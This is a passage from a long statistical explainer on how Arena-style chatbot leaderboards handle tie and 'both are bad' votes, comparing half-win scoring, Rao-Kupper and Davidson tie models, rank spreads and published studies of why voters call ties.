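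| Count ties as half-wins and both-are-bad votes as a loss for each model | 59.1% | 64 |

These figures measure different things, so none of them is the true gap. If voters who picked no winner had been forced to choose, the gap would be 121 points if they favoured the stronger model as often as the other voters did, 75 points if they split evenly, and about 89 points if 55% of them chose the stronger model.

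The approximation becomes less accurate as gaps grow. With the tie share fixed at 36.1%, the half-win rule has the following effect:

| Decisive win share (p) | Gap from decisive votes | Gap with half-wins | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| 55% | 35 | 22 | 64% |
| 80% | 241 | 140 | 58% |
| 90% | 382 | 196 | 51% |

Even a model that won every decisive vote would lead by only 263 points, because ties would keep its expected score at 82%. Voters may well choose "tie" less often when one model is much better, which would raise this maximum lead. The statistical models of ties in the next section predict how the tie share changes with the gap.

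For the best models, whose ratings are close together, the simple factor is accurate enough. If voters pick no winner in a third of a pair's matchups, a reported gap of 25 points would be about 38 points if only decisive votes counted. A 7-point lead, like the one between first and second place in November, would be about 10 or 11. The leading models would still be close together, so the half-win rule alone cannot explain why their ratings are so similar.

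Changes in the mix of votes can also change the gap. If one-model chats supplied a fifth of the votes in the worked example, and the stronger model still won 66.7% of those votes, the tie share would fall from 36% to 29% and the gap would rise from 75 points to 84, although neither model had changed. When Arena introduced these votes, it warned that scores might shift slightly. It also corrected for two biases in them, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards models from the same company as the earlier part of the chat. These corrections don't remove the difference in tie share.

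### Similar rankings on different scales

Chen and colleagues also fitted ratings without any ties, and these had a correlation of .999 with their main ratings. They used this to check that their results did not depend on how they decided which model was stronger. The correlation is good evidence for that, but it does not show that ties have little effect on the ratings.

A correlation measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope. If x is a set of ratings from decisive votes and the half-win ratings are

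y = c + 0.62 × x

then the correlation between x and y is exactly 1. Three models at 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 points might move to 1,000, 1,062 and 1,124. Every gap would have lost 38% of its size, yet the correlation would be perfect. To detect compression of the half-win ratings relative to the decisive-vote ratings, a researcher would need the slope of the line or the ratio between the two sets' standard deviations.

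A correlation of .999 also does not guarantee the same order at the top. It still allows scatter around the fitted line of about 4.5% of the ratings' standard deviation. If the standard deviation across all models were 150 points, the scatter would be nearly 7 points, about the size of the gap between first and second place in November. When models range from very weak to very strong, the large differences dominate the correlation, and a few changes in rank among closely rated models barely affect it.

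In its launch post, LMSYS compared win rates predicted from the ratings with actual win rates, calculated only from battles without ties, and found the predictions relatively good. If the ratings already counted ties as half a win, as Arena's later code did, the predictions were expected scores, and the actual rates should have been further from 50%. In the worked example, the prediction would be 60.7% and the actual rate 66.7%. The comparison might have revealed this change of scale, but with only about 4,700 votes spread over nine models, random variation would have made such a discrepancy hard to notice for most pairs.

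### Why half a win is a reasonable score

Despite the compression, the expected score produced by the half-win rule is useful. In the worked example, the stronger model wins 42.6% of all votes and loses 21.3%, a difference of 21.3 percentage points. Its expected score exceeds 50% by exactly half that difference. The half-win rating therefore measures how much more often people prefer one model to the other across all their requests, including those where they see no difference.

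Someone choosing a model often needs to know how frequently the choice would matter. If two models tie on 99% of requests and the better one wins 90% of the remaining votes, counting only decisive votes would put it 382 points ahead, as though it were a far better assistant. The half-win rule gives it a lead of about 3 points, which is a fairer guide to that frequency. If the rare decisive requests were the important ones, such as medical questions, the 3-point lead would be badly misleading, as would any other average over all requests.

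Counting ties as half-wins also cannot turn the winner of a head-to-head comparison into the loser. As long as at least one vote is decisive, S is above 50% exactly when p is.

With three or more models, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose model A wins 60% of its decisive votes against a common opponent and ties in 50% of all votes, while model B wins 58% of its decisive votes against the same opponent and ties in 20% of all votes. Counting only decisive votes, A leads the opponent by 70 rating points and B leads by 56, so A ranks higher. Under the half-win rule, A leads by 35 points and B by 45, so B ranks higher. Voters who have a preference choose A over the opponent slightly more often than they choose B over it, but they have a preference more often when the comparison involves B. The very high correlation that Chen and colleagues found suggests that such differences in tie shares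 do not change the overall order of the leaderboard, though they could still affect the order of closely ranked models.

Finally, the half-win rule uses every vote. If two models only ever tied, the rule would treat them as equal, while a calculation using only decisive votes would have no data on the pair. Leaving out ties would also discard about a third of the votes and overrepresent requests where voters saw a clear difference. Including ties does not necessarily make it easier to tell which model is ahead, because counting them as half-wins shrinks both the gap between the scores and their random variation.

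Problems arise mainly when people read a half-win rating as a chance of winning. For the pair in the worked example, the standard formula turns a 75-point gap into an expected score of 60.7%, but the stronger model won 42.6% of all votes and 66.7% of decisive ones. Likewise, a 400-point gap is often described as odds of ten to one. With ties included, it means an expected score of 10/11, which a model could reach with 82% wins, 18% ties and no losses.

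### Raw ranks and rank spreads

Ties in Arena's ranking come from overlapping confidence intervals, not from votes for a tie. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS calculated a model's rank by counting the models whose intervals lay entirely above its own and adding one, so several models could share first place. If all the intervals were correct, this method would never rank a model below its true position, but it could rank one above it.

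In November 2025, Arena (2025) began to report two figures instead. The raw rank simply puts the estimated ratings in order, with no shared places. The rank spread runs from a best to a worst rank, which Arena defines as follows:

- **Best rank:** 1 + the number of models whose lowest plausible rating is above this model's highest.
- **Worst rank:** 1 + the number of other models whose highest plausible rating is above this model's lowest.

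The best rank is the same as the old rank. The worst rank is new, and is the rank the model would have if its rating were at the bottom of its interval and all its rivals' ratings were at the top of theirs.

An example that LMArena published with Arena-Rank shows how this works. It lists ratings and 95% intervals for the top ten models in a set of about 140,000 votes. Applying the definitions to those ten models gives these spreads for five of them:

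| Model | Raw rank | Rating | 95% interval | Rank spread among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1,124 | 1,118–1,131 | 1–1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 2 | 1,098 | 1,082–1,114 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 1,093 | 1,078–1,108 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 4 | 1,079 | 1,073–1,086 | 2–9 |
| DeepSeek R1, May version | 7 | 1,074 | 1,067–1,082 | 3–10 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly first. The spreads of the other four models in the table overlap so much that they are all tied with one another under Arena's definition. The raw ranks are still the best guess at their order, but another sample of votes could easily change it.

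Two models' intervals can overlap even when the votes favour one model fairly strongly, so an overlap does not show that the models are equally good. The March preview's interval overlaps with that of a May preview of the same model, which had 1,075 points, 23 fewer than the March preview. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 9.6 points, so a 95% interval for the lead runs from 4 to 42 points and excludes zero. The separate intervals can still overlap because both ratings are unlikely to be wrong by a large amount in opposite directions at the same time.

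Two models' rank spreads can overlap even when their rating intervals do not. DeepSeek R1's highest plausible rating, 1,081.8, is just below the March preview's lowest, 1,082.0. Yet their rank spreads overlap from third to sixth place, because other models with wide intervals could finish above or below either of them. Arena would therefore call the two models tied.

Some of this caution is justified. Each interval in the example, taken alone, has a 95% chance of containing the model's true rating. With 427 models, about 21 intervals would miss the true rating on average. LMSYS pointed out that a ranking strictly requires intervals that are all correct at once, and these have to be wider. Anyone who searches a long leaderboard for pairs with a significant difference will also find some by chance.

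The number of tied ranks can change even when the models and their votes stay the same. When Arena introduced its new weights in July 2025, the intervals widened, and Arena told readers to expect more tied ranks, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model. To support a claim that two models are equal, Arena would need an equivalence test on the difference between their ratings, like the one used in taste research.

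## Two statistical models of ties fitted to Arena votes

The half-win rule gives a tie a score but does not predict how often ties occur. Between 1960 and 1970, statisticians published three statistical models that do, by giving each possible vote its own probability. For a single pair of AI models, all three can match the votes exactly and still give rating gaps that differ by tens of points, because they are based on different assumptions about people who vote for a tie.

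All three papers used the same example. According to Agresti (1992), it came from an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared typewriter carbon papers. The two later models extend Bradley-Terry. The slides *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010) call the half-win rule a "crude" alternative to them.

### Judges with a threshold

Forbidding ties, as Thurstone did, amounts to assuming that judges perceive every difference, as *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959) points out. In 1960, W. A. Glenn and H. A. David dropped this assumption by adding a tie threshold to his model. Weng (1960), in *A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties*, restates the result in a form equivalent to

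P(A wins) = Φ(d − τ)

P(B wins) = Φ(−d − τ)

This is the 2-AC model from taste research, except that the difference d and the tie threshold τ are in units of the noise in a comparison, not the scatter of a single item.

Glenn and David fitted their model by adding the ties to each side's wins. Suppose A wins 42.6% of votes, B wins 21.3% and 36.1% are ties, as in the worked example for the half-win rule. A then wins or ties 78.7% of votes, and B wins or ties 57.4%. These shares of the standard normal curve lie below 0.80 and 0.19. Half the sum of these two values gives a threshold of 0.49, and half their difference gives a d of 0.30.

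Weng tested the model on twelve colour experiments and four food studies, using both the normal curve and an alternative curve. In seven of the sixteen, the model's predictions missed the real votes with both curves by a margin that a correct model would exceed only one time in ten. A correct model would have failed only one or two. The failures are an early sign that one threshold may not suit every pair, though they do not show which part of the model was wrong.

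P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper added a threshold to the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. Ralph Bradley himself reviewed their work in a handbook chapter, *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982). If α and β are the strengths of A and B, the probabilities are

P(A wins) = α / (α + θβ)

P(B wins) = β / (β + θα)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

The number θ is at least 1 and works like a handicap. A wins as often as it would in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model against an opponent θ times as strong as B, and B faces the same handicap against A. If θ is 1, the probability of a tie is zero and the model is the same as Bradley-Terry.

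For two equally strong systems, the tie share, written T₀ here, is

T₀ = (θ − 1) / (θ + 1)

A T₀ of 36% requires a θ of 2.125, which is a handicap of 131 Elo points.

The logarithm of θ is the tie threshold on the score scale. *Paired comparison model*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, interprets it as the judge's "threshold of sensory perception". Bradley more cautiously calls it a threshold "in a sense" and links it to the ability to discriminate. That caution seems right, because giving consumers in taste tests new instructions changed their tie thresholds about fourfold.

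### Davidson's model has no threshold

R. R. Davidson took a different approach in 1970, treating "tie" as a third option with its own strength. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, describe the model and its properties. A win for A, a win for B and a tie occur in the proportions

α : β : ν√(αβ)

The tie option's strength is the geometric mean of the two systems' strengths, multiplied by a number ν that sets how common ties are. Doubling both strengths therefore changes none of the probabilities. Ties are most common between equals, where their share is

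T₀ = ν / (2 + ν)

A T₀ of 36% corresponds to a ν of 1.125.

Among decisive votes, A wins α/(α + β) of the time, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Davidson's model is therefore consistent with the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The model does not specify how large a difference the judge must perceive before naming a winner.

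Luce's axiom has a well-known difficulty, the red bus–blue bus problem, which Fang and colleagues mention. Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and taking a red bus, and the city adds an otherwise identical blue bus. The new bus should mostly attract red-bus riders, but the axiom implies that it takes the same proportion of drivers as of red-bus riders. A tie button raises a similar doubt, because it should mainly attract voters with weak preferences. If the axiom applied to the button, voters who chose a tie would favour the stronger system as often as everyone else does if they were forced to pick.

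Davidson's model also gives the half-win rule some support. Firth and colleagues note that its strength estimates depend on each system's wins plus half its ties, and on the total number of ties. If every pair of systems meets equally often, the model ranks them in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν. The usual half-win fit would also produce this order, but Davidson's formula converts the same points into larger gaps.

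In the Rao-Kupper formula, the probability of a tie is proportional to the product of the two win probabilities. A tie therefore counts in the fit as a full win for each side, although the handicap θ makes these win probabilities differ from ordinary Bradley-Terry ones.

### How much of the gap appears in the votes

Each statistical model has its own rating gap, 400 × log₁₀(α/β). In the Rao-Kupper model, forced choices would produce this gap if voters without a tie button always followed the stronger impression. In Davidson's model, they would produce it provided that Luce's axiom covers the tie button. We can then ask how much of this gap remains when a leaderboard uses the half-win rule.

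For small gaps, the answer comes from the slope of each curve where the systems are equal. Let x be the natural logarithm of α/β. One unit of x is about 174 Elo points. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a win rises by ¼ per unit of x near an even match. In the Rao-Kupper model,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−x))

and the slope at x = 0 is θ/(1 + θ)². B's chance of winning falls at the same rate. The expected score S is ½ plus half the difference between the two win probabilities, so it also rises by θ/(1 + θ)² per unit of x. The half-win fit converts S into a rating gap as though the slope were ¼. The fitted gap is therefore

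4θ/(1 + θ)² × x = (1 − T₀²) × x

When systems are close, the half-win gap is always about 1 − T₀ times the decisive-vote gap. Dividing the half-win gap by 1 − T₀ therefore gives a decisive-vote gap of (1 + T₀) × x, which is larger than the model's own gap, x.

In Davidson's model, decisive votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so they show the whole gap, while the half-win rule shows a fraction 1 − T₀ of it. By the same method, the half-win rule in the Glenn-David model shows a fraction e^(−τ²/2) of the forced-choice gap.

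With a T₀ of 36%, a gap of 100 points on each model's own scale would appear as follows:

| Model | Gap under the half-win rule | Gap from decisive votes |
|---|---|---|
| Glenn-David | 90 | 140 |
| Rao-Kupper | 87 | 136 |
| Davidson | 64 | 100 |

The half-win rule thus compresses the gap by 13% relative to the Rao-Kupper scale and by 36% relative to the Davidson scale. Dropping ties would remove this compression if the Davidson model is right, but would exaggerate the forced-choice gap by more than a third if the Rao-Kupper model is right. A half-win gap of 25 points, like the one between the best models of four companies in March, becomes 29 points on the Rao-Kupper scale and 39 on the Davidson scale.

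The two models give closer results when ties are rarer. With a T₀ of 21%, a 100-point gap would shrink to 96 points with the half-win rule under Rao-Kupper and to 79 under Davidson. The Rao-Kupper loss depends on the square of T₀, so it becomes negligible much sooner as T₀ falls.

### The same votes on different scales

The votes from a single pair cannot show which model is right. In the worked example, each model has two unknowns and two independent vote shares to match, so each fits perfectly. What differs is the gap, and with it the choice that tied voters would make if they had to pick:

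| Model | Gap between A and B | Tied voters who would choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Half-win rule | 75 | 50% |
| Glenn-David | 85 | 54% |
| Rao-Kupper | 88 | 55% |
| Davidson | 121 | 67% |

The models thus differ in the lean they assign to voters who pressed the tie button. In the threshold models, these voters lean less strongly than those who picked a winner. Near an even match under Rao-Kupper, their lean is T₀/(1 + T₀) of the lean among decisive voters, or about a quarter when T₀ is 36%. Under Davidson, they lean as strongly as decisive voters.

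An experiment could settle this by asking voters who call a tie to choose anyway. Jastrow's forced answers with the lighter weights are close to such a test. If the answers he gave at confidence 0 again count as ties, the Glenn-David model predicts 65% correct answers in forced choice, the Rao-Kupper model 72%, and Davidson's model, together with Luce's axiom, 86%. The actual figure was 68%.

This is good evidence for a threshold in Jastrow's case, but he was one trained observer, and the totals pool three different weights. His ties would also have been far more common than Arena's. An Arena voter may choose a tie because both answers contain the same correct number. That voter has no hidden preference to recover, so even the Rao-Kupper model overstates how much the voter leans toward one answer.

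Pairs with different gaps offer another test, since the two extensions of Bradley-Terry predict that ties become rarer at different rates. With a T₀ of 36%, they predict:

| Decisive win share of the stronger system | Tie share, Rao-Kupper | Tie share, Davidson | Own gap, Rao-Kupper | Own gap, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 36% | 0 | 0 |
| 67% | 34% | 35% | 89 | 120 |
| 80% | 29% | 31% | 181 | 241 |
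| 90% | 20% | 25% | 294 | 382 |

The two statistical models predict nearly the same tie share for closely matched systems. When one system wins two thirds of the decisive votes, telling the two models apart from that pair alone would take more than 20,000 votes, even if T₀ were already known. Lopsided pairs are more informative, but only if the same T₀ applies to all pairs.

This helps to explain why Bradley found that the two models "give very similar results in applications" and thought the choice between them seemed to be a matter of intuitive appeal. He also reports Davidson's proof that their tests for any difference become equivalent in large samples. The two models therefore usually give the same answer on whether systems differ, and roughly the same expected votes. The choice still affects the size of a rating gap, because models with similar predictions can have rating scales that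 differ by a third.

### Thirty fits to 1.37 million votes

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues fitted both statistical models to Arena votes in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, posted in 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their data, current to September 2024, contained 1,374,996 votes on 129 AI models. The votes covered 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs of models.

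Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. Ameli and colleagues do not say whether that figure includes both-are-bad votes, but it probably does not, because removing those votes from Chen and colleagues' data would leave a similar tie share, 22.9%. The T₀ for Ameli and colleagues' data may therefore be closer to 21% than to 36%.

The researchers compared 30 configurations. Six used the Bradley-Terry formula, either counting ties as half-wins or leaving them out, twelve used Rao-Kupper and twelve used Davidson. The original forms of Rao-Kupper and Davidson, with one tie parameter for all pairs, missed the tie data by more than 10%. Rao-Kupper fitted slightly better, with an average loss of 1.0095 per vote against 1.0100. Over so many votes, even this small difference would be overwhelming evidence for Rao-Kupper if both models were otherwise adequate, but neither was, because their errors on ties were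 so large.

Ameli and colleagues' solution was to give each pair its own tie parameter. Estimating 3,455 separate parameters could have led to overfitting, so they built them from a smaller set. Each AI model i receives a list of k adjustable numbers, gᵢ, and a list of k fixed weights, φᵢ. The logarithm of the tie parameter for models i and j is then

ηᵢⱼ = gᵢ · φⱼ + gⱼ · φᵢ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Each side contributes to the total. The researchers had considered multiplying the contributions instead, but a low value for one model would then have suppressed ties with every opponent.

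With k set to 20, the list has 2,580 adjustable numbers, nearly as many as there are pairs. The fixed weights come from a cosine formula applied to each model's position in the list, so they reflect nothing known about the models. This makes the method flexible but hard to interpret, since a high gᵢ does not simply mean that model i ties often.

The paper reports that this factored model reduced errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude. The improvement was smaller for individual pairs of models. The next table gives the typical error in the number of ties per pair, weighted towards pairs with many votes. For the held-out columns, Ameli and colleagues fitted the models to 90% of the data and predicted the other 10%.

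| Tie parameters | Rao-Kupper, fitted votes | Rao-Kupper, held-out votes | Davidson, fitted votes | Davidson, held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| 1 per AI model | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| 10 per AI model | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| 20 per AI model | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

Using ten parameters per model roughly halved the error on held-out votes. With twenty, the fit to the original votes kept improving, but predictions of held-out votes were about as poor as with a single parameter. Ameli and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, although they use a twenty-parameter configuration to illustrate their rankings.

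A second measure of held-out performance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is less favourable. It compares the predicted shares of wins, losses and ties with the actual ones, and lower is better. Every pair counts equally, however few votes it has. Rao-Kupper scored 0.0316 with one tie parameter and 0.0317 with ten per model, so the extra parameters brought no gain. They seem to help mainly with pairs that have many votes. Davidson improved from 0.0328 to 0.0295 with the same change, but did best with one parameter per model, at 0.0276.

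A single tie parameter describes Arena votes poorly, and moderately flexible tie parameters better predict votes on frequently compared pairs. Rao-Kupper does slightly better when all pairs share a tie parameter, but Davidson often does better on held-out votes when the parameter varies between pairs, so the results do not settle which model describes judges better.

### Rankings barely change

Ameli and colleagues compared the 30 rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The values ranged from 0.96 to 1. The two rankings that differed most disagreed on the order of about 2% of pairs, or about 165 of the 8,256. The top of the ranking was stable, and most changes occurred further down.

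The treatment of ties affected the ranking of models less than another extension, which let the noise in a comparison vary from pair to pair. In Thurstone's terms, some models' impressions can then scatter more than others', or rise and fall together. Whether a configuration included this extension explained most of the differences between rankings, but the extension hardly improved predictions of held-out votes. For the Bradley-Terry model with half-wins, the full version reduced the error on fitted votes from 29.7 to 17.4, but on held-out votes only from 27.4 to 27.1, so there is little reason to trust the changes in rank that it produced.

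Kendall's tau, like the correlation that Chen and colleagues reported, would not change if every gap shrank by a third. The stable rankings are therefore compatible with the large differences in scale derived above. The paper does not report how much the gaps differed between its configurations.

A flexible tie parameter also reduces how much ties affect the ratings. If Davidson's model had a separate free parameter for every pair, it could match each pair's tie share exactly, whatever the two strengths were. Ties would then carry no information about strength, and the ratings would be identical to those from a Bradley-Terry fit that leaves ties out. The factored model with k = 20 comes fairly close to this extreme.

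Unlike the Davidson model, the Rao-Kupper model still uses the tie share to estimate the gap between two systems, even with a free threshold for every pair. In the worked example, it would still give 88 points, while Davidson would give 121. Extra tie parameters therefore do not remove the disagreement about scale.

### Judges, requests or models

In Rao and Kupper's original model, the threshold describes the judge. If the threshold changes with the pair, it cannot describe only the judge, unless different people vote on different pairs. The change could have at least three explanations.

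Some pairs of models may give more similar answers than others. Two versions of the same AI model tend to do well and badly on the same requests, so the difference in quality between their answers varies less. If voters keep the same threshold but the noise in the comparison is half as large, the threshold doubles relative to the noise, which squares θ. For equally strong systems, a tie share of 36% would rise to 64%, even though the voters were no more cautious. The rating gap would also double if the average difference in quality stayed the same.

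How much ties shrink the gap also depends on the requests. Some requests have one short correct answer, which both models may give in nearly the same words. Suppose this happens on 20% of requests and voters always call a tie there, while on the other 80% they follow the Rao-Kupper model with a T₀ of 20%. The overall tie share between equals is again 36%, but the gap under the half-win rule is now 96% of the forced-choice gap instead of 87%, because forced votes between indistinguishable answers would have split evenly anyway. So the tie share can be high even when the gap is only slightly smaller than under forced choice.

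Finally, different pairs may have had different voters. Cautious voters call more ties on every pair they see, so if they happened to vote mostly on certain pairs, the fitted thresholds for those pairs would be higher.

How Arena pairs models helps to separate these explanations. As long as the site picks the two models without regard to the user or the request, every pair available at a given time should get a similar mix of users and requests. Apart from random variation, differences between those pairs' tie parameters must then come from the models' answers. These differences would still depend on who votes, since two models that differ only in their mathematics will tie more often when voters cannot check it.

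Comparisons across time are harder to interpret. A pair of models from 2023 and a pair from 2024 faced different requests and possibly different voters. A parameter for each pair reflects all of these differences, and Ameli and colleagues' data combine votes from many periods. Their formula attributes the contributions to the models, but differences in requests or voters could also explain them.

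Fitting separate tie parameters for voters and types of request would give more direct evidence, but it requires several votes from each person. Arena could also pit a model against itself. Both sides would be equally strong, so the share of ties would directly estimate T₀ for that model's answers. If T₀ still varied greatly between models with the same voters and requests, the variation would have to come from the answers.

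### Use in 2025 and 2026

The older models remain in use. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) mentions Davidson's model as a way to account for ties when the details of every pairwise comparison are known. It also considers a procedure that avoids ties by showing the judge the same two items again until the judge can decide. Researchers have also used Rao and Kupper's formula to train reward models.

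Ordinary Bradley-Terry is still the usual starting point for ranking AI models. In a September 2026 survey, Fang and colleagues describe it as the baseline and cite Ameli and colleagues' work among the extensions. They place both Rao-Kupper and Davidson in a general family in which the probability of each vote depends only on the difference between two scores. Pair-specific tie parameters fall outside this family because they allow two pairs with the same score difference to have different tie shares.

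Half-win scores can become inconsistent as a result. Suppose A beats B in 60% of decisive votes, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 69%, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If ties make up 20% of votes for the first two pairs but 80% for A against C, the expected half-win scores are 58%, 58% and 54%. A appears closer to C than to B, even though B lies between them. A half-win fit cannot match all three scores, while a Davidson model with pair-specific ties would recover the original strengths.

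Arena has apparently kept the half-win rule, perhaps because changing it would hardly affect the order of the leaderboard. Computing time is unlikely to be the reason, since Ameli and colleagues' Rao-Kupper model with ten tie parameters per AI model took about three and a half minutes to fit. With a T₀ of 36%, switching to Rao-Kupper would still widen small gaps by about 15%, and switching to Davidson would widen them by 56%.

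## What voters mean by "tie" and "both are bad"

A statistical model can reproduce the number of ties on Arena without explaining why people vote for them. People may vote for a tie because the two answers are equally good, or because the question was so easy that any model would get it right. Someone who votes "both are bad" may still think one answer is better. To learn what these votes mean, one study examined the prompts that lead to ties, and another followed votes on unchanged models for more than a year.

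### Ratings that ignore ties

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that a tie mostly reflects the prompt rather than showing that the two models are equally able. If a prompt is very easy, both models will succeed, and if it has only one correct answer, both will probably give the same answer. If so, moving the two models' ratings closer together after every tie would make the ratings worse.

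The researchers tested this on three public sets of Arena votes. The largest had about 106,000 text battles between 55 models. Another had 24,000 battles between AI search systems, and the third had 30,000 between models that interpret images. In each set, 30% to 40% of the votes named no winner, which suggests that the researchers counted both-are-bad votes as ties.

The researchers went through each set in order, predicting every vote from the current ratings before updating them. They used four rating systems: Elo, an online version of Bradley-Terry, Glicko-2, and TrueSkill. The last two also track how uncertain each rating is. They ran each system twice, once updating the ratings after every vote and once skipping the updates after ties. Both runs included predictions for the ties.

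Skipping those updates made predictions more accurate by an average of 0.5% for TrueSkill and up to 3.0% for Elo. These gains are relative, and accuracy was low to begin with. On the search battles, for example, Bradley-Terry went from 46.3% correct to 47.3%, while someone who always predicted a tie would have been right 30% to 40% of the time. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no gain, so having fewer updates does not explain the improvement.

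A change of scale might explain part of it. With Elo, Glicko-2 and Bradley-Terry, Tang and colleagues predicted a tie whenever the two models' expected scores differed by no more than a set margin. They chose the margin using the first 5% of the votes, with tie updates switched on, and kept it when they switched those updates off. But ratings computed without ties are more spread out, so the same margin covers fewer pairs and the system predicts fewer ties.

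That alone can improve accuracy. Suppose two models are 60 points apart under the half-win rule and tie in 35% of votes. The stronger one wins about 41% of the votes, so predicting a win is correct more often than predicting a tie. If the original margin was too wide, stretching the ratings would have corrected it by accident. Leaving out updates at random does not test for this, because it keeps the scale the same.

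Tang and colleagues ran two better checks. First, they repeated the comparison over a range of margins. Ratings that ignored ties predicted ties better at every level of accuracy on wins and losses. Second, they measured accuracy on decisive votes alone, which depends on the order of the two ratings and not on the margin. Ignoring ties raised this accuracy by a median of 0.7%. With Glicko-2 on the text battles, it rose from 61.26% to 61.85%, or roughly 400 more correct predictions among some 65,000 votes.

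So ignoring ties probably produces an order that predicts decisive votes slightly better. This is not very surprising, since ratings that ignore ties are fitted only to decisive votes, while ratings that count a tie as half a win estimate expected scores. It also does not show that ties are unrelated to how close two models are. For example, Davidson's model with a separate tie parameter for each pair ignores ties when estimating strength, but still allows equal models to tie most often.

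### Easy prompts and similar answers

Tang and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0 as on other prompts, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts with a subjectivity of 0 (both figures are risk ratios). If 36% of other battles end in a tie, about 49% of battles on very easy prompts do.

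Ties were not significantly more or less common at the other grades, except that the most subjective prompts produced fewer of them. The effect therefore seems to come from prompts at the bottom of each scale. Many of these prompts may get a 0 for both difficulty and subjectivity, as a question about the capital of France would.

Combining ties with both-are-bad votes could also have hidden an effect of prompt difficulty. In Chen and colleagues' data, voters rejected both answers in 14.7% of battles on easy English prompts and 17.2% on all English prompts. Harder prompts might therefore lead to fewer ordinary ties but more rejections, and the total would barely change.

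When two models both answer an easy question correctly, a voter can call it a tie without having missed anything. Forcing voters to choose would shrink the measured gap just as much. The smaller gap is still weak evidence of how the models compare on difficult work.

Tang and colleagues recommended that rating systems take the prompt into account, which researchers at Arena had already done. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to rate 130 models on a given prompt. One version also uses the Rao-Kupper formula to produce a tie threshold for each prompt, so a simple factual question can have a high threshold and a request for a poem a low one. Their method predicted held-out votes much better than a single leaderboard did, although that improvement also reflects how the models' ratings change with the prompt, not just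 how the chance of a tie does.

Models that write similar answers also tie more often. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared related and unrelated models in 1.8 million Arena votes. Different versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, and different sizes from the same generation in 43%, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Most of this difference remained among pairs with equally close ratings. Pairs whose answers used more similar wording also tied more, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.43.

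Yet when voters did choose between related models, they agreed more than the ratings predicted. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models predicted 60.3%. Across all pairs of versions of the same model, decisive votes were as lopsided as the Bradley-Terry model would predict if the rating gap were 37% larger. For pairs of different sizes of the same model, they matched a gap 26% larger.

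A tie threshold can account for both findings if comparisons between related models contain less noise. If unrelated models tie in 35% of votes, and noise is 22% lower for two versions of one model while voters keep the same threshold, the Rao-Kupper model predicts 44% ties and a 37% larger decisive-vote gap. Both match the observed figures. For different sizes of one model, 17% less noise reproduces the 26% increase in the decisive-vote gap and predicts 41% ties, slightly below the actual 43%.

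This calculation is rough because the observed tie shares are averages over pairs with different gaps. Bakshi and colleagues estimated the two effects separately and left the threshold explanation for later work. Their result for versions falls from 37% to 21% when they keep all ties and fit Davidson's model.

### Closely rated models

Tang and colleagues also examined how the frequency of ties varies with the difference between the two models' ratings. They sorted all 106,000 text battles by that difference and found risk ratios for a tie close to 1, except in the tenth with the largest differences, where they were between 0.89 and 0.96. They concluded that the prompt predicts a tie better than the closeness of the ratings does.

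That may be true, but a nearly flat pattern is weak evidence against a tie threshold, because the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both predict that ties are almost as common between fairly close AI models as between equal ones. If equal AI models tie in 36% of votes, the Rao-Kupper model predicts ties in 34% of votes at a gap of 100 points and 27% at 200. Davidson's model predicts 35% and 32%.

The most lopsided tenth of battles is more informative. A risk ratio of 0.89 would lower a tie share of 35% to 31%, the share the Rao-Kupper model predicts at a gap of about 150 points. If the gaps in these battles were typically much larger than that, ties declined more slowly than the model predicts. The published results group battles by percentile, not by points, so they do not show how large the gaps were.

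*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a much clearer relationship between ties and how evenly matched the models are by looking at pairs of models rather than single battles. Among pairs with many votes, the tie rate correlated at −0.575 with the size of the preference among decisive votes. The median tie rate rose to 21.1% among the most evenly matched pairs. This is consistent with the other result, because a drop in the tie share from 34% to 27% hardly helps to predict one vote but is easy to see in the average of several thousand.

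### Harsher verdicts on the same models

Chen and colleagues tested whether users who complain that an AI model has become worse may have become harder to please. They used Arena's public log of votes from May 1, 2023, to August 14, 2024, and kept only battles between models that should not have changed. These were either dated releases that companies keep fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or models whose weights are public. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

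New and better models kept joining the site, so a simple average over all votes would mix changes in the models with changes in the voters. The researchers therefore estimated how votes on each pair changed over time, and combined the trends:

| Outcome | Average | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
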